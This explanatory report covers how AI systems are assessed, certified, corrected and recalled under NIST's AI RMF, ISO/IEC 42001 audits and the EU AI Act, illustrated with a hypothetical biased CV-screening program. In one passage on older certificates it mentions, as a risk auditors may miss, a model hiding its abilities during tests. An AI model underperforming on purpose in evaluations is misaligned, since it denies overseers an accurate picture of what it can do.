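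### How many notified bodies there are for AI

A notified body can assess only the types of AI system named in its designation. The European Union's Omnibus lists codes for these types, eleven for regulated products and three for biometric systems. Further codes for technologies such as generative AI supplement these. The list has no codes for systems used in hiring, education or credit.

Several provisions of the Omnibus suggest that lawmakers were worried about a shortage of designated bodies, although it doesn't state how many have been designated so far. An organisation that wants to assess AI under several product laws needs to apply only once. Notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked the bodies' independence and competence.

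These existing bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The European Parliament and Council say the bodies' temporary power to assess AI lasts 18 months from the Omnibus's entry into force, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. A body that hasn't been designated by then may be unable to assess AI when manufacturers need it to. Because a provider that needs a certificate can't launch without one, a shortage of notified bodies could delay safe products as well as dangerous ones.

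Even where a notified body is involved, it may not be entirely independent of the provider. These bodies are usually private organisations, and Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to bodies under contract to the providers they assess. A provider can generally choose its notified body, so these bodies have a reason not to seem too strict. The provider can't submit the same application to two bodies at once, but it may be able to try another after a refusal.

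The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment required for a system within its remit. A facial recognition system might need one from the office if one company built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can cancel the delegation if the body does the job badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly. The AI Office's remit excludes most AI in regulated products, so this arrangement will mainly affect biometric systems.

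### Checks by the organisation that uses the system

Some deployers must also carry out their own check. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council would have to do one before using the CV program to fill vacancies, but a supermarket chain would not.

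The council would describe how, how often and for how long it planned to use the program, who would be affected and what harm they might suffer. It would also explain how people would oversee the program and what it would do if something went wrong. It could refer to the relevant parts of any data protection impact assessment it had already written.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The council must notify the authority but doesn't need its permission to start using the program.

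The council might learn about the gap between men and women from the CV firm's instructions for use, because Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires them to describe, where appropriate, how the program performs for particular groups. The council could then refuse to use the program or demand a better ratio before signing a contract. The CV firm could still sell the program to everyone else, but if enough large employers made the same demand, it would probably have to fix the program to stay in business.

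## Correcting faults under NIST and ISO, and what a certification auditor can do

A program that passes every test before release can still go wrong in use. Suppose the CV-sorting program selects women at 0.82 times the rate of men when it goes on sale, but at only 0.70 times a year later. Under both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, the firm that sells the program decides what to do about this. But a firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also has to satisfy an auditor that it handles such problems properly, and it can lose the certificate if it doesn't.

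### Switching a system off under the AI RMF

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) deals with faults after release mainly in the Manage function. Under MANAGE 4.1, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, ways to appeal or override the system's decisions, incident response and recovery. Under MANAGE 4.2, it builds measurable improvements into its updates. Under MANAGE 4.3, it tells the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and documents how it recovers from them. The CV firm would therefore tell the employers that use its program, and arguably also the women the program marked down.

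MANAGE 2.4 calls for an organisation to have the means to replace, disengage or deactivate a system that performs in a way inconsistent with its intended use, and for staff to know who is responsible for doing so. GOVERN 1.7 adds procedures for retiring systems safely, because an abrupt shutdown can also do harm. For example, an employer halfway through sorting 5,000 applications would need another way to finish.

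Neither provision specifies when the firm should switch the program off. Whether a ratio of 0.70 is inconsistent with the program's intended use depends on how the firm described that use. If the firm wrote "rank applicants by likely performance", it could argue that nothing was wrong. The AI RMF Playbook, NIST's companion collection of suggestions, goes a little further. According to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by an American privacy group, NIST suggests applying protocols and metrics to decisions about bypassing or deactivating a system. The firm could, for example, decide in advance to take the program offline if the ratio stays below 0.75 for two months.

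The firm could also do nothing. If monitoring shows that a system has drifted, NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook, gives the same four options as before release, including accepting the risk. NIST also says organisations may use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. No one outside the firm checks which suggestions it used, or whether its off switch works.

Planning for a shutdown is still worthwhile because it can expose practical problems early. For example, if employers run the CV program on their own computers, the firm may have no way to deactivate it unless the firm built one in before the sale.

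### ISO/IEC 42001's procedure for correcting faults

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what to do about faults in Clause 10.2, which is a requirement for certification. The clause applies to nonconformities and has five steps in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), which is identical to the international text. Here is how the CV firm might follow them if it discovered that its staff had stopped running the monthly fairness test required by its own monitoring plan:

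1. **React.** The firm brings the problem under control, corrects it and deals with the consequences. It runs the test, finds a ratio of 0.70, restores last year's version of the program and asks employers to look again at recent rejections.
2. **Look for the cause.** The firm finds that the employee who ran the test had left and nobody had taken over. It also checks for similar problems, and learns that the same employee used to test its software for recommending promotions.
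3. **Act on the cause.** The firm assigns both tests to a permanent role and sets up an alert for late results.
4. **Review the effect.** Six months later, it checks that staff have run every test on time.
5. **Change the management system if necessary.** It adds a handover of testing duties to its procedure for departing staff.

The firm has to keep records of the nonconformity, the actions it took and how well they worked. Restoring the old version only corrects the immediate problem. ISO/IEC uses the term "corrective action" only for action that removes the cause and prevents a recurrence. In this example, corrective action begins at the third step.

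The procedure is sensible but leaves a lot to the firm. The firm must evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause, and its corrective actions must be appropriate to the effects of the nonconformity. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't require the firm to stop selling a faulty product in the meantime. The CV firm could keep the program on sale at 0.70 while it looked for the cause, as long as it could persuade an auditor that it had the problem under control.

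Some controls in Annex A help a firm learn about faults and tell others about them. They include a process for reporting concerns (A.3.3), system monitoring and repairs (A.6.2.6), a way for interested parties to report harm (A.8.3) and a plan for telling users about incidents (A.8.4).

ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker on shutdowns. NIST's table matching the two frameworks pairs NIST's outcome on responding to previously unknown risks with the standard's Clause 10.2. It pairs MANAGE 2.4, the outcome on deactivating systems, with none of the main clauses, only with guidance on intended use, information for users, technical documentation and responsible development.

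### When a faulty product counts as a nonconformity

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a biased program isn't automatically a nonconformity. The program may be faulty while the management system works as intended, or the other way round.

| What happens at the CV firm | Is it a nonconformity? |
| --- | --- |
| The monthly test shows 0.70, and the firm follows its plan and restores the old version | Probably not, because the management system caught the fault |
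| The plan calls for monthly tests, but nobody runs them | Yes, even if the ratio is still 0.82 |
| The plan requires at least 0.80, the test shows 0.70, and managers ignore it | Yes, because the firm has broken its own procedure |
| The firm identified bias as a risk but never decided how much was acceptable | Yes, because the standard requires criteria for acceptable risk |

In the first case the firm still has some duties. Clause 8.1 requires it to consider corrective action when its controls don't achieve the intended results. Clause 8.3 requires it to review its treatment of a risk and update its plan if that treatment proves ineffective. So a certified firm can't record the 0.70 and do nothing more, although it may decide after a review to accept the result.

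The distinction makes sense for a standard that covers every kind of organisation. But each firm sets its own limits, so one with loose limits may avoid nonconformities more easily than one with strict limits.

### How certification works

A certification body audits a company and issues its certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including those for quality and information security. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) reproduces it unchanged. In July 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, access to the client's documents and how to calculate the length of an audit. Audits for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates issued before then predated these rules.

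The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors review the company's documents, clarify which sites and activities the certificate will cover, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit the company to see whether it does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch work in progress and read records, including internal audit records. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

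A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify, and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole management system, but auditors must check what the company has done about earlier nonconformities.

Auditors class a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise as minor. One missed fairness test at the CV firm would probably be minor. A year of missed tests could be major, because it would raise significant doubt that the firm was controlling its process effectively. Several minor nonconformities involving the same requirement can also count together as a major one.

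This classification determines what the company must do to get its certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan for correcting it. *Addressing non-conformities*, a guide by the compliance software vendor Sprinto, says that companies typically have 90 days to close one. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it and dealt with its cause. If the certifier can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

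This six-month limit applies to the age of the audit evidence and doesn't require the company to fix anything. A company that doesn't want to make the correction can withdraw its application and keep selling.

### What an auditor can do about a dangerous product

An auditor has very few powers over the product itself. Under Standards Malaysia's text, if auditors find an immediate and significant risk, for example to safety, the lead auditor must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. The certifier can then change the audit plan, alter the scope of the audit or end it. The procedure does not let the auditor order the client to stop using the product.

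The auditor generally can't warn the public either. Certifiers must keep what they learn about a client confidential unless the client consents in writing, or the law or the certification rules require disclosure. This rule is useful because companies would show auditors much less if they expected it to appear in the press. But if an auditor discovered that the CV program was marking down women, the employers using it might never find out.

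Auditors aren't supposed to tell the company how to fix a problem, because they would later have to judge their own advice. They describe the nonconformity and the evidence for it, and the company works out the cause and the remedy. They also see only a sample of the company's work, and must say so in every audit report. According to a note in the rules, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", although auditors consider whether the management system can ensure that the company meets its legal duties.

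Between scheduled visits, a certifier depends largely on what others tell it. A certified company must report without delay anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard, such as a change of ownership or a major change to its processes. Outsiders can also complain to the certifier, which must investigate complaints about companies it certified. It may do so through an audit at short notice, so a customer worried by incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 could prompt an extra audit of a certified developer. The certifier, the company and the person complaining then decide together how much of the outcome to publish.

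### Losing a certificate

Under clause 9.6.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier can suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate. It must suspend the certificate if, for instance, the company's management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or the company refuses to allow audits as often as required. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. The certifier restores the certificate if the company resolves the problem, and otherwise withdraws it or narrows it to exclude the parts that fall short.

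*Understanding the status of your certification*, from BSI, the British certifier that also publishes national standards, lists failure to resolve major nonconformities among BSI's grounds for withdrawing a certificate. Clients may also ask BSI to withdraw their certificates.

If the CV firm manages its promotion software well and its CV program badly, the certifier can narrow the certificate to exclude the CV program. The narrower certificate is more accurate than one that covers both, but the auditors would no longer examine the product that most needed it. The firm could also still truthfully advertise its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, provided it didn't suggest that the certificate covered the CV program.

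After the certifier withdraws a certification, the company has to stop using advertising that refers to it. The certifier can enforce this through its contract with the company, in court if necessary. The company may also lose customers whose contracts require a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 provides for no fine. The company can still sell its existing products, release new ones and leave the original fault uncorrected.

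Outsiders can't easily tell how often certifiers use these sanctions. Certifiers have to tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid, but they don't have to publish a list of suspensions, so a company could lose its certificate and regain it a few months later without most of its customers noticing.

### Who pays the auditor

The company that wants the certificate chooses the certifier and pays it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls this a potential threat to impartiality, and many of its rules are meant to reduce that threat. A certifier may not advise a client on setting up its management system or carry out the client's internal audits. Someone who has advised a company as a consultant should normally wait two years before auditing it. The certifier must also assess its own finances, show that commercial pressure doesn't affect its decisions, and consult interested parties about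 threats to its impartiality.

These rules do well at preventing auditors from checking their own work, but they do less about the conflict of interest created by the fee. Like notified bodies, certifiers have a reason not to seem too strict, and the rules let a company transfer its certificate to another certifier. Accreditation bodies, which vet the certifiers, are supposed to stop them from competing by lowering their standards, but they too see only a sample of the audits.

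An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this usual arrangement, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the figure was 59% in independent measurements. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

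Certifiers of AI management systems may well be more honest than Gujarat's pollution auditors were, since they work under international rules and have reputations to protect. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone. But leniency is harder to detect in AI certification, because whether a company's impact assessment was thorough enough is a matter of judgement, whereas a second person can recheck a reading of chimney smoke.

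### Which AI developers hold certificates

Several large developers have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which vary in scope. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports one for those two products. Oracle has announced one for Oracle America.

The certificate concerns the way Microsoft manages the two products, although the headline could give the impression that an auditor had tested and approved the products themselves. Certifiers must forbid their clients to put the certification mark on a product or to imply that the certificate covers the product itself, but readers of a press report may not understand the difference.

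It is less clear whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists three audit programmes for the company's enterprise products, all concerned with security or privacy, and doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001. StackPosture, a website that tracks software companies' certificates, recorded in June that OpenAI did have one. OpenAI's own list is the better evidence for those products, but it doesn't rule out a certificate with a different scope.

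OpenAI's security certificate shows why scope matters. OpenAI said its certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, covered its API (the interface through which developers use its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It didn't list the version of ChatGPT that the general public uses.

It is unclear from Anthropic's case how much a surveillance audit would catch. On the normal schedule, the company's first audit was due by about January 2026, when its filters against biological weapons misuse were still off for contractors' chats. The auditors may not have looked at those filters, or the chats may have been outside the certificate's scope. The auditors may also have found the problem and reported it. The public can't tell which, because audit reports are confidential too.

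### Evidence from older certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same general structure as the older standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001), whose effects researchers have studied for much longer.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without one, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited power to monitor and punish its members. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation.

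In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't fall.

These studies give some reason to think that certification can improve a company's behaviour even when the auditor can't stop anything. But neither study assigned certificates at random, so the certified companies may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. For example, an ambitious new manager might both seek a certificate and cut pollution.

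The comparison with AI is also loose. A factory's managers can set a target for a known pollutant and measure it every year. An AI developer can do something similar with the selection rates of a CV-screening program, so certification might help there. For a risk such as a model hiding its abilities during tests, the developer may not have a reliable measurement to improve. An auditor who finds the paperwork in order will then learn little about the model.

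## Correcting, withdrawing and recalling AI systems under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that discovers a fault in a high-risk system will have a legal duty to deal with it. If the provider does too little, a national authority will be able to take the system off the market, a power that nobody has under the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

Most of these rules don't apply until December 2027, so the examples below assume that the CV firm launches a new version of its program in the EU in January 2028. The firm has set a minimum of 0.80 for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, but a year after the launch it finds that the ratio is 0.70.

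### Duties that need no order

Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its high-risk system, as appropriate, if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the system doesn't comply with the Act. The provider must tell its distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority.

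The duty begins when the provider "has reason to consider" that something is wrong, so the CV firm couldn't escape it by ignoring its own test results. But the firm chooses the remedy, and might keep selling the program while retraining it. It would have to defend that choice if an authority asked.

The duty also depends on a breach of the Act. As under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm that had set itself a looser limit would find it easier to argue that no breach had occurred.

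Deployers have less choice. Article 26(5) requires them to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must stop using it and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. A large employer might notice that the program was rejecting too many women, but one that receives 50 applications a month probably wouldn't, because a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

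The provider is better placed to spot the problem, since it can combine data from many employers. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout the system's life, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisations, but authorities may find such plans harder to compare.

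Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The latest dates run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
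| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The CV firm would probably have 15 days to report, because EU equality law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring. It could send an incomplete report first and add details later. Before informing the authority, it could not change the program in a way that might affect a later investigation of the causes. The authority would have seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

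### From an investigation to a ban

Article 79 sets out what a national authority does if it has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk. An incident report or a complaint from a rejected applicant might give it that reason. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and the authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code.

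The authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must work with the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality authority. Article 79 sets no deadline for this evaluation, so it could take months. The CV program could stay on sale in the meantime unless the authority used its separate powers against products that pose a serious risk.

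If the authority finds a breach, it must tell the company without undue delay to correct, withdraw or recall the system. *Article 79*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, gives the company at most 15 working days to do so, or less if a product law sets a shorter period. The company normally has at least 10 working days to comment before the authority decides, but the authority can skip this step in an emergency.

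Fifteen working days is not long to retrain and retest an AI system. The CV firm might have to go back to an older version or stop selling the program until the new version was ready. It would have to take the same action for every copy it had supplied in the EU, even if only one country's authority had complained.

If the company doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures itself. Although the system is already on sale, the authority can ban or restrict it in its own country, withdraw it or recall it. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states, and include the company's arguments.

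When one member state's authority takes a measure against an AI system, the other states' authorities and the Commission can object. If nobody objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the system in their own markets too. If someone objects, the Commission consults the first state's authority and the company, then decides under Article 81 whether the measure was justified. If it was, every member state must restrict the system. If not, the first state must lift its measure.

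| Step | Usual time limit | Limit for a practice banned by Article 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other states or the Commission object | 3 months from the notification | 30 days from the notification |
| The Commission decides, if there is an objection | 6 months from the notification | 60 days from the notification |

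A contested case could therefore last about seven months after the authority's first demand, but neither article suspends the national ban while the Commission decides. The company would have to ask a court to suspend it. Even an authority in a country as small as Malta can start a process that removes a product from the whole EU.

How well a withdrawal or recall works depends on how the provider distributed the system. As with a voluntary shutdown, the CV firm may be unable to disable copies that run on employers' own computers. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming" to return the system or put it out of use, so a measure may count as a recall even if it only partly succeeds.

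The problem is worse for a system that anyone can download and copy. The Omnibus's recitals on the new ban on sexual imagery say that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on the provider's distribution strategy, "such as open-source releases". This is realistic, since a provider can't recall files from strangers' computers, but it may give authorities the least control over the releases that are hardest to reverse.

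### Misclassified systems and systems that comply but are dangerous

A provider can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. Article 80 lets an authority challenge that conclusion. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it sets a deadline for the provider to bring it into compliance. If the provider doesn't take adequate corrective action, the authority can ban or withdraw the system as it would under Article 79.

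The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Article 80 sets no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time. This is fair to a small company that misread a complicated law, but a provider with a plausible excuse might sell a high-risk system for years and comply only when caught.

The European Commission's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The national authority must consult the relevant fundamental rights body, then require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The authority may set the deadline, and the 15-day limit doesn't apply. The Commission decides whether the national measure is justified, but has no fixed deadline for doing so.

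Article 82 is the Act's strongest check on a provider's own view of acceptable risk. Even if the CV firm showed that it had tested the program properly, stayed above its own minimum and signed an accurate declaration of conformity, the authority could still decide that the program discriminated too much. The article doesn't mention withdrawal or recall, but the firm would presumably have to stop selling the program if nothing else would remove the risk.

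The article applies only to high-risk systems. If an ordinary chatbot proved dangerous without breaking the Act's rules, an authority would have to rely on another law, such as the EU's general product safety rules.

### Fines

Article 99 sets three maximum fines for breaches involving AI systems. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The table compares the CV firm, assumed to be small and to have a turnover of €20 million, with a company that has a turnover of €10 billion.

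| Breach | Maximum | €10 billion company | CV firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €1.4 million |
| Most duties for high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €200,000 |

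The Omnibus extended the lower maximum fines to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat too large to count as medium-sized, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €3 million for failing to correct a high-risk system, and up to €35 million for selling a banned one.

These are maximums, and authorities must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the company did to reduce the harm. A provider therefore has a financial reason to correct a fault before anyone orders it to.

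Failing to correct a faulty system under Article 20 falls in the second row of the table. Article 99 does not list ignoring a national authority's order under Article 79, so the penalty depends on each member state's law. The authority can still ban the product if the company refuses to act, and if the product is profitable, a ban may cost the company much more than a fine.

### Which powers authorities can use now

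Articles 20 and 26 are part of the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Articles 72, 73, 80 and 82 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply yet, so in practice they can't be used until it does.

Authorities can already use Article 79 against some other systems. The Act's recitals, reproduced on the EU law website Springlex (2024), say the procedure should cover banned systems, as well as systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. Authorities could therefore issue an order over a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is a machine, if the omission put people at risk. Providers of generative AI already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking its output in a machine-readable way.

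Authorities can act most quickly under the bans. The European Commission explains in its guidance that the bans apply to every AI system, regardless of when the provider put it on the market. If a company were selling software in December 2026 that read employees' emotions to judge their motivation, an authority could order the company to withdraw it within 15 working days.

Authorities gained the power to fine before the power to order a withdrawal. Article 99, which provides for fines, has applied since August 2025, but *Europa ya puede multar por estos ocho usos prohibidos* (de la Torre, 2026) dates effective supervision of the bans from 2 August 2026. Authorities therefore could not use the Act's own procedure for removing a banned system during the first 18 months of the original eight bans.

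Even after December 2027, the Act's rules on correction and recall will not apply to many high-risk systems, because those already on the market are exempt from all the Act's rules except the bans. If the CV firm had launched its program for private employers in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, Article 20 would not require it to correct the bias, and an authority could not use Article 79 to order a recall.

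The exemption may even discourage repairs. A significant design change brings the whole system under the high-risk rules, so a firm that redesigned its program to remove the bias might also have to pay for a conformity assessment. It could avoid that cost by leaving the program alone, although it could still face discrimination claims. Much will depend on whether authorities treat retraining a model as a significant change.

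### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first group covers systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the company that made the model or by another company in the same corporate group. The original Act had already given the AI Office powers over a system when its provider had also built the model. The second group is new and covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act.

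OpenAI's ChatGPT belongs to the first group, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. X is a very large platform, so the AI Office would enforce the new ban on sexual imagery against Grok on X. The CV firm's program would remain under a national authority even if it ran on OpenAI's model, because the two companies are unrelated.

The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions to the first group. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They also remain responsible for most deployers. If a bank misused ChatGPT, a national authority would deal with the bank and the AI Office would deal with OpenAI.

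The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and some more detailed ones. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to preserve data. If it suspects a breach, it can open an investigation, and it must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that there was a breach. It then orders the company to comply within a "reasonable period", with no fixed number of days. Before restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system, it must notify the national authority concerned.

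A company can offer commitments during the investigation. If the AI Office finds them adequate, it can make them binding and close the case. This could fix a fault sooner than a long dispute would, but the company proposes the remedy. The AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or turns out to have given misleading information.

The AI Office can also put more financial pressure on a company than Article 99 alone allows. It can fine a company for breaking any applicable rule in the Act or ignoring an order, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies, which could come to about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

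The Commission argued that central supervision would be less fragmented for developers of these models and systems. It should also help smaller countries, whose regulators might struggle to investigate OpenAI or Google. But a national authority that suspects a fault in ChatGPT can no longer act alone. It has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will take up the case.

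A national authority may be unable to finish investigating a high-risk system under its supervision because it lacks information about the underlying model. It can then ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

The new arrangement will work only if the AI Office has enough staff. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give it adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

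### How many national authorities are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. Many missed the deadline. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had designated both:

- Cyprus
- Denmark
- Finland
- Hungary
- Ireland
- Italy
- Lithuania
- Malta
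- Slovenia

Another twelve had designated one of the two, announced their choice or proposed a law. The remaining six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had designated neither. Of the EU's five largest economies, only Italy had finished, while Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands were still working on legislation.

The Commission's own list is shorter. Each country must name a single point of contact for the public and for other governments, and in April 2026 the Commission listed eight, three of them awaiting final national approval. It listed none for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although all four had designated authorities by the institute's count. Part of the difference may be administrative delay, since a country can appoint an authority before the Commission lists it. By July, *Single Point of Contact*, a page on the website of Germany's network regulator,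 the Bundesnetzagentur, described a contact point for Germany too.

A later survey looks more encouraging. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) recorded 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway on 1 September, and only two of the 30 countries had no defined arrangement. But the survey may count some planned authorities, because it describes Austria and Belgium as having chosen a central authority when neither had formally appointed one in June. The total is also a poor guide to how many countries are ready, because Ireland alone has designated 15 authorities.

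Even where a law exists, it isn't always clear whether an authority can act. The Future of Life Institute records that a Danish law designating three authorities took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the 2025 law may not have covered the rules that began in August 2026.

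Spain's position is similarly uncertain. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that the country's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. But Spain's law implementing the Act was still a draft in June 2026. A company fined before the law passes might well challenge AESIA's authority to fine it.

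The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to designate an authority, but this is slow. Until a country has a working authority, people there may have nobody to complain to about a banned system, unless the AI Office supervises that system.

### Orders and fines so far

As of early December 2026, news searches had found no public report of an order, ban or fine against an AI system under the Act, including under Article 5. They also found no sanction by AESIA, one of the earliest agencies set up for this work. Uuk mentions no such measure in describing a 16 November meeting at which the AI Office updated the Act's advisory forum on enforcement. The searches didn't cover the press and official registers of every member state, so they could have missed a smaller case.

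Authorities have had little time to use their power to order withdrawals, which they gained in August. The high-risk rules had just been postponed, so authorities had mainly the bans and transparency duties to enforce. In September, member states were still coordinating their work on the Act through the European AI Board, which discussed enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between authorities, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*.

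The public may also never learn of some enforcement. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, and name the companies. Article 79 requires national authorities to tell the Commission and other governments about provisional bans, but doesn't require them to tell the public. A company that quietly withdraws a product after a warning may never appear in a public record. The Commission should eventually know more, because national authorities must report to it each year on banned practices and what they did about them.

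## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The AI Office can order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT because ChatGPT is an AI system. The general-purpose models inside such systems come under different articles of the AI Act, which give the Commission weaker powers to stop a release. A developer doesn't need approval to release a model in the EU, even one that poses systemic risk. After the release, the Commission can demand information about the model, test it, ask the developer to withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses.

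### Releasing a model

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers plan training runs of this size well in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model before training ends.

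A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the provider has to supply the evidence and the Commission has wide discretion in judging it. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. These decisions determine the provider's duties. Notifying the Commission doesn't start a waiting period, and the provider can launch without a reply.

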